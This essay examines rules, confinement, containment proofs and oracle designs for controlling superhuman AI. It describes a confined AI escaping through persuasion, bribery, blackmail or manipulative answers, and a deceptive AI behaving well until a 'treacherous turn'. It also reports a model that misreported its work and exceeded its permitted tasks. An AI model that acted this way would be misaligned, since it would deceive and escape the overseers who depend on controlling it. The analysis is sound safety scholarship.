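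In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, the computing consultant Roger Clarke (1993) treated the stories as one long thought experiment about controlling machines by rules, and collected many cases where the rules failed. In one, a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. In another, a murderer has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it, and neither robot knows enough to refuse. Clarke wrote out several further laws implicit in the stories, and found that the longer list made the existing problems worse and created new ones. He thought some weaknesses were probably inherent in any set of laws.

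These are all faults in how the rules are worded or applied. Correcting them all would not resolve Vinge's dilemma, because even a perfectly clear rule can make a machine less useful than competing machines.

"Little Lost Robot" (1947), one of the stories Clarke discussed, comes close to Vinge's point. People at a research station have to work for short periods in radiation that does them little harm, but the robots keep "rescuing" them. The officials therefore order robots without the clause about failing to act. The new robots let people work, but they are more dangerous because one could drop a heavy weight over somebody, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall. The officials loosen the rule because it gets in the way of the work, which is what Vinge expected real developers to do.

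Asimov mostly avoided the problem of competition. In later stories he made the Laws part of the mathematics of the robot brain, so nobody could design a working brain without them, and robots bound by the Laws had no unfettered versions to compete with. Vinge assumed that people building real machines could leave such rules out.

### An attempt to formalise "do no harm"

A year after Vinge's essay, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn part of the First Law into something a program could follow. They worked with planning software, which takes a description of the world, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

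They defined two kinds of constraint. Let *C* be a condition, such as "every file is either on the backup tape or still on the disk".

- A plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if no step makes *C* false anywhere that it was true at the start.
- A plan satisfies *restore(C)* if everything that *C* covered at the start is true again at the end, except where the goal itself requires otherwise.

The agent must obey *dont-disturb*, which is for safety, even against a direct order. An order overrides *restore*, which is for tidiness, such as closing drawers or compressing files again after use.

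Suppose the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. It checks the effects of the deletion against each constraint and finds that deleting the file would break a rule if the file is not on tape. It then has up to four ways to respond. It can go ahead if the supposed damage was already there at the start. If the deletion does harm only under certain conditions, it can make sure that those conditions do not hold. It can take another step that prevents the violation, such as copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it must reject the deletion and look for another way to reach the goal.

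This design removes one of Asimov's favourite problems, conflict between rules. *dont-disturb* only forbids the agent to make things worse, so an agent that changes nothing breaks no such rule, and any set of these rules is therefore consistent. Whoever writes *C* must still decide what counts as harm.

Weld and Etzioni's analysis found that rules can make planning faster or slower. Checking a new action takes little time, and ruling actions out can speed up the search by leaving fewer plans to consider. But a safe plan may be much harder to find, so the planner may have to search far deeper and may never finish. Tidiness adds goals and so takes extra time, though not much where most actions are easy to reverse. How much a rule hinders the agent therefore depends largely on whether there is another way to do the job. The rule about files adds only one step if a tape drive is available, but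 without one the agent may be unable to do as it was told.

The method also assumes that the planner has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. None of these assumptions would hold for a superhuman machine working among people. Weld and Etzioni also left out most of the clause about failing to act. They warned that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. Such an agent would be clearly inferior to an unfettered one, much as Vinge predicted.

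### Bostrom's criticism, and the rules in use now

Bostrom called the method of working out what people value and coding it into the machine "direct specification". *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a commentary on his book by the philosopher John Danaher, presents Asimov's Laws as the classic example. Bostrom doubted the method because people do not know exactly what they want and, even if they did, would struggle to express it precisely enough in code.

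*Superintelligence 14* questions how much the known failures prove. Asimov's stories and similar examples show only that a few people, thinking for a short time, have not produced a set of rules without loopholes. A thousand researchers working for a decade might do better. The usual reply is that human values are fragile, so a specification with one small error may be almost worthless, like a telephone number with one wrong digit. The notes call the extent of this fragility controversial.

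Bostrom doubted that anyone could write safe rules, whereas Vinge supposed that they could and asked how much ability the machine would lose by following them. The two objections reinforce each other. A developer who cannot define harm exactly can still forbid everything that resembles it. Such a rule catches more of the harmful cases but also forbids much useful work, so the vaguer the developer's idea of harm, the more ability a safe machine is likely to lose.

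Developers today mostly write rules in ordinary language, rather than coding them in logic, and train a model to follow them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that places some of the company's own rules above the instructions of the businesses and people who use its models, an order that resembles that of Asimov's first two Laws. The constitution that its competitor Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on the model's judgement and has only a short list of absolute prohibitions. Using ordinary language avoids much of the difficulty of exact coding, but developers lose the guarantee that Asimov's engineers had, because a model trained to follow a rule is likely to do so but can still break it.

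### How much ability do the rules cost?

An early result with language models seems to go against Vinge. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used people's ratings of answers to train models to do what users asked. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the ordinary, unfettered GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

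But much of this training taught the models to be helpful and follow instructions, while Vinge was writing about rules that stop a machine from doing things. The trained models also did worse on some standard language tests, though Ouyang and colleagues reduced the decline by mixing in more of the original kind of training.

Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a simple difference on a set of general tests:

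*tax = score before safety training − score after safety training*

If a model's score falls from 80 to 76, for example, the tax is four points. Researchers disagree about which abilities to test. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only a fall in reasoning performance. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a broader measure, the usefulness lost on harmless requests, and compares it across languages. That comparison needs a version of the model without safety training as a baseline. Otherwise researchers might blame safety training for poor answers in a language the model never handled well.

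None of these definitions counts the refusal of a harmful request as a loss in itself, but Vinge's word "ability" could well include it. To somebody who wants a weapon, a machine that refuses to help is worse than one that agrees. Better training cannot remove that part of the loss, because the rule is meant to make the machine refuse.

There is evidence that the rest of the tax can be real. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax in 2021. It also reports that Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that safety training can disrupt the reasoning of models built to work through problems step by step.

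The size of the loss, however, depends on how developers train the model. One method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the model learns to be safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats the loss as a kind of forgetting, and adjusts the training steps so that, to a first approximation, they don't affect the model's performance on general text. *SAVeR²* proposes three stages: teaching the model to reason about safety, selecting examples of moderate difficulty, and training the model on rewards that a program can verify. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the evidence is a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, and does not support the assumption that safety must always reduce usefulness.

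This weakens Vinge's first premise as a general claim, because some rules barely reduce a machine's ability and better methods can shrink the loss from others. It does not refute his claim about rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe. Nobody has measured how much ability those rules would take away, because nobody has built a machine that meets that standard. The rules that today's models follow most of the time may have little effect on ability partly because they are not very strict.

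*EvalSafetyGap* also discusses a possible reason why so little ability is lost, the "shallow alignment hypothesis". It holds that some safety training changes a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. Studies of selected models are compatible with this, though they do not show that safety as a whole is only a filter added at the end. If the hypothesis is right, a rule that barely affects the rest of the model takes away little ability, but someone who wants the unfettered version may also find the rule easy to remove.

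Making a model more capable can also make it less safe. The same review of earlier work describes a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that training a model on step-by-step reasoning can badly damage its safety. A developer trying to keep up with its rivals could therefore weaken the rules by accident when it improves the model's reasoning.

### Does competition favour machines with fewer rules?

Unlike Vinge, Weld and Etzioni expected society to reject autonomous agents unless people had some credible means of making them safe. Buyers do have reasons to avoid a program that deletes their files, and in that case the safer product is also the better one.

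The two predictions apply to different harms. Users have good reason to pay for rules that stop a machine from harming them, but they may prefer a machine without such rules if the harm falls on strangers, on a rival country, or on everybody some years later. An army, for example, may well want a machine because it will do harm.

Safety researchers already allow for competitive pressure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method in which developers add synthetic text to the material a model learns from at the start. The paper recommends the method partly because it appears to have only a marginal effect on general ability and needs no new algorithms, which makes developers more likely to adopt it. This reasoning is a mild form of Vinge's second premise. It also suggests a way to respond to the pressure, since developers have less reason to leave out a rule that barely reduces performance.

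In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage its models' risks, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge was a commitment by a company, not a rule built into a machine, but the reasoning is close to Vinge's because Anthropic made its caution depend on what its rivals do.

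Anthropic also sells one model under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the stricter safeguards hindered no customers, there would be little point in offering a version with looser ones. Still, the stricter version remains on the market, whereas a simple reading of Vinge would suggest that it should have disappeared.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case against Vinge's view. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported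 what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. The company gave up a more capable product, at least for a time, because the model did not keep within its limits well enough.

The case is weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the decision. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, a spokesperson said more models would follow soon. The company was also under heavy scrutiny after its models had broken into another firm's systems in July. The decision shows that a leading developer can hold back a more capable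 model while others compete with it, but not how long it could keep doing so if a competitor released a similar model that satisfied customers.

Vinge's conclusion also does not require every developer to abandon the rules. One unfettered machine might do serious damage even if most others had rules. The outcome might then depend on whether the rule-bound machines were numerous or advanced enough to stop it, and even machines that strict rules had made somewhat less capable could help.

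To deal with this problem, Clarke's longer list of laws includes a "Procreation Law", which forbids a robot to help design or manufacture another robot that is not subject to the Laws. This would stop obedient machines from building unfettered ones, but it would not stop people. Clarke saw that human manufacturers would also have to be legally barred from making robots without the Laws, but Vinge thought competition would defeat that kind of ban.

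## How did later writers develop the argument about confining AI?

Later writers extended Vinge's argument about confinement. The philosopher David Chalmers worked out how strict the confinement would have to be, Nick Bostrom considered it alongside other safety methods, and a group of computer scientists looked for a mathematical proof. The forum user satchlj, however, quoted Vinge's paragraph on physical confinement in *satchlj's shortform* and wondered whether anyone has had a really new insight into the broad problem since.

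### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided constraints on an AI into internal ones, which concern its design, and external ones, which concern its relations with people. This is close to Vinge's division between built-in rules and physical confinement. But Vinge's keepers confine the machine and use its results, whereas Chalmers wanted confinement to let people check that a system was benign before they gave it free access to their world.

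Chalmers proposed building the first systems inside a virtual world. A system could act freely there without directly affecting anything outside, and its makers could study its behaviour and internal processing under many conditions. They would choose the laws of the simulation so that no action inside it could let a system out. Chalmers called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity". In principle, generations of machines could design their successors inside the simulation without anything escaping.

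He then argued that the ideal is impossible, or at least pointless. A system that has no effect on people is no use to them, so they must at least be able to observe it. Once they do, information passes from the virtual world into theirs and affects what they think and do. The laws of the simulation govern only what happens inside it, so its makers can still give the system more access, and what they observe may persuade them to do so.

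Chalmers's argument extends Vinge's objection, in which the prisoner gets free by giving advice. It implies that keepers who asked for no advice would still be exposed, because watching a machine is already a way of receiving information from it. A machine that knew it had observers could choose its behaviour with them in mind without ever addressing them.

How well the system could do this depends on what it knows about its keepers. Chalmers concluded that a leakproof world must stop information from leaking in as well as out. The keepers should not talk to the system or tell it anything about people. Even quirks in the simulation's design might reveal something about its designers. Chalmers joked that the inhabitants could start an "unintelligent design" movement and search their world for signs of its creators' weaknesses. He thought a machine far more intelligent than humans might find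 hints that nobody knew were there.

The content of the data was crucial for Chalmers because he thought a confined machine could work out much of human psychology from human texts alone. Developers now train language models on enormous collections of human writing, so they break his rule before any confinement begins. They could hardly follow it without giving up this way of training, because the models get most of their ability from that writing.

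Chalmers also considered a kind of mind that Vinge's example leaves out. Vinge's prisoner in the house is only faster than a human, and Chalmers did not count extra speed as extra intelligence. He used "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds that human by at least as much as the human exceeds a mouse. He thought that people could not hold an AI++ in a virtual world: "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." This claim is about what Vinge called strong superhumanity, and it includes a condition that Vinge left unstated, that the machine wants to escape. But Chalmers offered no calculation like Vinge's about years and seconds. He assumed that an AI++ could understand people well enough to predict their responses to it, which a machine with very little data about people might not be able to do.

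Chalmers was more hopeful about the early stages. With AI and AI+, he thought it reasonable to expect an initial period in which people could observe the systems without handing over control. He considered a simulation almost certainly safer than giving the first systems robot bodies, which could injure people and might compete with them for space and energy. If the systems turned out badly, their makers could leave them in isolation. He was reluctant to have anyone switch off the simulation, since that would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious, but he thought the makers could slow it down to remove any advantage in speed.

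Minds in a virtual world can run only as fast as the underlying computer allows, and simulating a physical world in detail would take enormous computing power. A design that needed less power would give the world simple physics and run the minds as separate programs. Inhabitants who examined their own simulated bodies would then find no brains in them, and Chalmers expected them to conclude that mind is separate from matter. They would also find it hard to improve themselves, which he thought might be good because it would give people time to examine them. He admitted that competition might lead developers to ignore any constraint that slowed them down, as Vinge had said of built-in rules.

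Chalmers may have become less confident in the idea over time. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, reports that he presented simulated worlds as the safest route, one that would let people control the effects of an intelligence explosion. It lists four maxims: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (ways out, after the film *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slow. In the 2010 paper he called the leakproof singularity "an unattainable ideal", and his list had grown to seven maxims, beginning with developing human-based AI first if possible. But the blogger may have left out reservations he expressed in the talk.

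### Where Bostrom placed confinement

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated confinement as one possible answer to the "control problem" of ensuring that a superintelligence acts in people's interests. The reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 13* divide this problem in two. A project's funders need its developers to follow their wishes, as any employer does, and the developers need the AI to follow theirs. Vinge wrote only of "masters", as if the people guarding the machine had the same interests as the people its escape would harm, but a guard may have his own reasons for letting it out.

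Bostrom sorted methods of controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists the eight methods he described, three of which clearly correspond to something in Vinge's essay.

| Class | Method | How it works | Counterpart in Vinge |
|---|---|---|---|
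| Capability control | Boxing | Limit what the AI can reach and what information passes in and out | The prisoner in the house |
| Capability control | Incentives | Make the AI depend on rewards that people control | None |
| Capability control | Stunting | Run it on inferior hardware or give it inferior data | None |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous | None |
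| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Program ethical principles into it | Asimov's Laws |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Teach it to act within certain limits | Perhaps his "performance rules" |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for choosing good moral rules | None |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Add AI to a mind that is already benign, such as a human one | Intelligence amplification |

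When Vinge called confinement impractical, he considered it only by itself. The list shows that it could be combined with other methods. Slower hardware would slow the machine's thinking, and a tripwire might shut it down before confinement failed. But stunting a machine also makes it less useful, which is the same problem Vinge saw in strict rules, and a tripwire works only if its designers know which signs of danger it should detect.

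Even so, Bostrom did not expect confinement to hold a superintelligence. He wrote that "Human beings are not secure systems", especially against a superintelligent persuader, in a passage quoted in Reason magazine's review. According to Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he thought limits on an AI's abilities could be useful early in its development, but that nobody should expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time". He therefore agreed with Vinge that confinement would fail, and with Chalmers that limits could help early on.

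He was also concerned with timing. In a commentary on his chapter, the technology-ethics institute IEET explains that people would have to put any of these methods in place before the AI became superintelligent, since afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over them. If Vinge was right that the first superhuman machine will probably surprise its own makers, they would have to confine systems they believed were harmless.

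Bostrom also raised a problem for Chalmers's hope of learning a machine's character by watching it in a box. He imagined a team that tests a developing AI in a sealed environment, finds that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, and takes this as evidence that smarter machines are safer. But a weak machine with harmful aims would also behave well if it expected to be caught. Bostrom called the moment when such a machine stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

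Chalmers's rule against giving the system information is a partial answer, because a machine that does not know about its observers has no reason to fake good behaviour for them. But if the machine did learn about them, its good behaviour would look the same as before, so the observers would need a way to read its aims from its internal processing. Chalmers mentioned this kind of inspection but did not explain how it would work.

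Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, argued that even perfect confinement may only delay the danger. If one team has built a superintelligent machine and successfully confined it, other teams are probably not far behind, and they may be less careful. Governments that see how powerful such a machine is may also put speed ahead of safety. Chalmers heard similar reasoning when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might try to prevent such machines. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build one first.

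Muehlhauser and Bostrom's argument relies on competition, which Vinge's case against physical confinement did not, so it is useful to readers who doubt his thought experiment. It is less conclusive, however, because it depends on how large a lead the careful team has. A team two years ahead could use its confined machine to study how to make the next one safe. Muehlhauser and Bostrom themselves recommended confinement as an extra precaution while developers work on safe AI.

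### Fast minds and better minds

Bostrom also distinguished kinds of superintelligence that largely match Vinge's. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). This is Vinge's weak superhumanity, without the suggestion that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

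The second definition is a little narrower than Vinge's strong superhumanity, because he set no minimum speed. A mind that was far better than a human's but took a year over each answer would count as strongly superhuman for Vinge, yet it would be easier to confine because its keepers would have plenty of time to study what it told them. Bostrom's definition excludes this case. It still does not require the mind to be faster than its keepers, so it does not support Vinge's picture of a prisoner with years to plan between one word and the next.

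Bostrom's third kind, collective superintelligence, consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing one. The closest thing in Vinge's essay is his second route to the Singularity, in which a large computer network and its users "wake up" together. Vinge never considered confining a group of minds. Its members could divide the planning and keep one another company during the long waits for a reply. They might also disagree or inform on each other, and their keepers could try to exploit that.

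One can doubt that speed and quality are really different. Alan Turing pointed out in 1948 that a disciplined person with paper, a pencil and a rubber can carry out any computation, one step at a time. If a superhuman mind is a program, a person could in principle work through it by hand, and the remaining difference would seem to be speed. No dog could do this, so we may learn little about fast humans from Vinge's example of the fast dog. But a person could work through the program without understanding it, just as a clerk can follow a formula without knowing why it works. Keepers who could reproduce every step of a machine's reasoning might still not know whether its advice was safe.

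### A proof from computability theory

The computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and his colleagues took a more formal approach. Their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, and the revised version they published in a journal in 2021 contain the same proof.

It depends on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this for every program and every input.

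The usual proof starts by supposing that such a program exists, called *Halt*. Somebody could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses *Halt* to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and does the opposite. It runs for ever if the answer is "stops", and it stops if the answer is "runs for ever". When the contrary program is given its own text, any answer *Halt* gives about it will be wrong, so *Halt* cannot exist.

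Alfonseca and colleagues described a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They called the machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. Vinge was concerned with whether a machine could get out of a closed space, whereas containment in their sense requires a perfect filter that stops every harmful action and allows every harmless one.

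The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure *Harm(R, D)* that always finishes and always gives the right answer to whether running *R* on *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Build a new program, *HaltHarm*, that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if that ever finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
3. While *T* is running it is cut off from the world and can hurt nobody. *HaltHarm* therefore does harm if *T* stops, and does none if *T* runs for ever.
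4. Apply *Harm* to *HaltHarm*. If the answer is "harmful", *T* stops. If the answer is "harmless", *T* never stops.
5. *Harm* would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so *Harm* cannot exist.

For example, suppose *T* checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that there is no such number. If the conjecture is true, *T* runs for ever and the harmful step never comes. A correct answer from *Harm* about this short program would therefore settle the conjecture.

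So far the proof applies to programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that such a machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They concluded that no single procedure can contain it in every case.

They drew a further conclusion from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem rules out a general test for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If superintelligence is such a property, people may be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. Vinge had also expected the arrival to be a surprise, but for the more practical reason that researchers would think they were only adjusting parameters. His reason seems better, because people recognise intelligence in one another every day without a test that works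 for all possible programs.

### What the proof leaves open

Soon after the journal version appeared, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a criticism, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It traces the core of the argument to Rice and objects to how the original paper applied it. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but people who build an AI want to know about one particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

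Engineers already prove things about particular programs, a practice called formal verification, and CSER points out that they have done it for an operating system. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that this works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would need to take in the state of the world to help with epidemics or climate change. This is a serious practical worry, but it does not prove that containment is impossible. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and CSER answers that engineers could design a machine that does not run arbitrary programs. Turing's person with a pencil could also run any program, yet people mostly choose their actions for reasons that others can understand.

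Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with "busy beavers". Among the simple machines of a given size that eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols. The best five-state machine they could cite, which two researchers found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. Nobody then knew whether it was a busy beaver, because about forty other machines seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled those cases and proved that the 1989 machine was a busy beaver. No general method exists for all sizes, but people solved this size by working through the hard cases one by one, which took decades even though these machines are vastly simpler than any useful AI.

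The halting problem also concerns ideal machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so with a fixed input it must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, and in principle someone could find out which. This helps very little in practice, because even a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, far too many to check.

A more useful way around the theorem is to accept a test that rejects some harmless programs but never approves a harmful one. *Harm* has to judge both kinds correctly, but a cautious tester can approve a program only after proving it harmless, and reject all the rest. It would reject *HaltHarm* whatever *T* was, because *HaltHarm* contains a harmful step that the tester cannot prove will never run. Some of these rejected programs would have run for ever and hurt nobody. Weld and Etzioni's planner works on the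 same principle when it rejects an action that it cannot make safe.

In the 2021 version, but not in the preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues accepted that approximate solutions are possible. They wrote that, at best, people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They did not add that all the errors could be false alarms. The main drawback of a cautious tester is that it rejects useful programs, and the theorem does not establish how many. If the tester passes only AI that is too simple to be useful, it is no better than a sealed metal cage. Other researchers have written engineering papers on how to balance security against usefulness in a confined system.

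Publicity for the paper went well beyond the proof. IMDEA Networks, where one of the researchers works, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown that "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". Alfonseca was more careful in one respect, telling Yuan (2021) that the theorem might remain "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever built such a machine. He also thought it would be impossible to fully control even a machine of human intelligence, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but prisons still hold most of their prisoners, so incomplete control may still be very useful.

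### Keepers who act on advice

Vinge's argument that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" depends on the machine being far more capable than its keepers and having a motive to escape. The theorem assumes neither, so it is not a rigorous version of his argument. It applies even to the programs on a home computer, and it would hold if the keepers were as quick and clever as the machine.

The theorem is also compatible with perfect containment. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues supposed for the sake of argument that people had contained a superintelligence and were testing it to decide whether to let it out. Vinge denied that anyone would ever be in this position, because in his scenario the keepers free the prisoner by accident.

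The theorem bears on Vinge's argument at only one point, his unstated premise that keepers cannot reliably tell safe advice from harmful advice. It shows that no automatic checker can predict everything that would follow from every possible program, which rules out one perfect defence, a checker that vets each piece of advice. It does not show that the keepers would misjudge the particular designs they received, or that they would act on a design they had failed to check.

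Alfonseca and colleagues observed that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and nothing terrible has happened, but they doubted that this experience would carry over to superintelligence. Vinge's thought experiment suggests a reason they did not give. A test with a low error rate is reassuring when harmful programs turn up by chance, as most software faults do. But the prisoner in the house chooses what to hand over. If the prisoner can find the one case in a million that a test gets wrong, the test may fail every time.

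## Can a machine that only answers questions be made safe?

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay written in 1962, three years before the paper that Vinge quoted, I. J. Good imagined that people would educate a machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Such machines would work on the hardest problems in science and, if properly "motivated", could make useful political and economic suggestions. Good thought there should sooner or later be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

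He was partly joking. If America and Russia built the first two, he wrote, the machines would presumably hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to connect themselves into one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

United Nations control would determine who may ask the questions and might prevent a race between owners, but it would not protect people from the effects of following the answers. Good also treated two machines' agreement to merge as a hopeful sign, whereas later oracle designers try to stop the machines from cooperating.

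Good expected his machines to contain the "brains" of simple robots, so he did not limit them to giving advice. "Oracle" now refers more narrowly to an AI designed to affect the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and found considerable difficulties. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. It might get free through bribery, blackmail or pretended kindness, or by giving answers whose subtle effects eventually led to its release.

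The last of these is Vinge's helpful-advice objection. An oracle is the arrangement he attacked, because its answers are the advice.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles with three other types of AI. The reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 15* summarise most of the comparison.

| Type | What it does | Present-day example |
|---|---|---|
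| Oracle | Answers questions | Pocket calculator |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards long-range aims | Automated trading system |
| Tool | Works like ordinary software, with no aims of its own | Route planner |

Bostrom thought these types do not differ much in what they could ultimately achieve, because each could more or less imitate the others. If people ask an oracle for a plan and carry it out, they get roughly what a genie would have given them. The types differ in how people might control them. A genie is harder to confine because it has to act on the world, so people who plan to confine one physically may do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions.

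Even so, Bostrom did not conclude that the oracle is clearly the safest. An oracle that works perfectly would give its operator enormous power, which the operator might misuse. He suggested that builders might make the oracle refuse any question it predicted would lead to catastrophe if answered. Somebody would then have to define catastrophe, which brings back the difficulty of writing rules for a machine.

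Some people have proposed avoiding the problem by building an oracle without any goals. Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, pick out what matters in its data, and find one good answer among a vast number of bad ones. A person who answers "7:30" when asked the time doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, but only because they have already done the work of buying a watch and learning to read it.

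This shows that answering hard questions takes a great deal of directed effort, but not that the effort must aim at changing anything outside the machine. A program that factors large numbers also searches extensively, but only for a pair of numbers. The practical difficulty is keeping a much more capable machine's aims equally narrow while people read and act on its answers.

### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

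In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the highest possible reward for escaping, and can give at least one answer that would lead to its release. If its keepers simply ask a question and read the reply, the oracle will choose an answer that frees it.

One remedy is to switch the oracle off before anyone sees its answer. This removes its reason to manipulate its readers, but also its reason to help them. The "counterfactual oracle" restores the reason to help. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the answer from everyone and sends it to an automated system, which later scores the prediction against what happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke called this an erasure. The rest of the time, the keepers switch the oracle off with a reward of zero before reading its answer.

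Let *F* be the quantity that the keepers ask about, such as a company's share price in three months, and let *o* be the oracle's answer. *I* equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

*R = I × S(F, o)*

*S* is a "proper scoring rule", a score whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation of *F*. One such rule is minus the squared error, *−(F − o)²*. Adding a constant makes the scores positive without changing which answer is best.

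Armstrong and O'Rourke did not specify the probability of an erasure. Suppose it is 1%, and the oracle's score is 1,000 minus the squared error. If nobody reads the prediction, the share price will be either 40 or 60, with equal probability. The oracle could honestly predict 50, or it could predict 70 to try to get investors who read it to push the price up.

| Answer | Expected score if hidden (1%) | Reward if read (99%) | Expected reward |
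|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 − 100 = 900 | 0 | 9 |
| 70 | 1,000 − 500 = 500 | 0 | 5 |

The higher prediction might well move the market, but only if people read it, and then the oracle gets no reward. The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it does best to report what it expects to happen if the answer stays hidden. For the same reason, it gains nothing from a message that would persuade its readers to open the box. The small chance of an erasure reduces the expected reward for every answer by the same factor, so it does not affect which answer is best.

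However, the oracle's reward must be exactly zero when users read its answer. Suppose a manipulative answer had a 1% chance of persuading its readers to restart the oracle and credit it with 1,000 points. That answer would be worth 0.99 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 9.9 points, which is more than the honest answer earns. Making erasures rarer gives users more answers but shrinks the honest reward, so an even smaller chance of a later reward would make manipulation worth more than honesty. The design depends on the oracle maximizing only the reward it receives before its keepers switch it off.

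The automated scorer must also be beyond the oracle's influence and able to judge an answer without human help, which limits the questions keepers can usefully ask. They can ask whether a medical treatment will work only if they are prepared to test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden and report the result to the scorer. They can ask many such questions at once and add up the scores. They can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is. But they can't usefully ask for a design for a new kind of power station, because no simple program can score the design while everyone is forbidden to look at it.

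Keepers must also accept that some questions will go unanswered. If they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Its prediction would then again include an oracle's influence. With a 1% chance of erasure, the keepers would have to leave one urgent question in a hundred unanswered.

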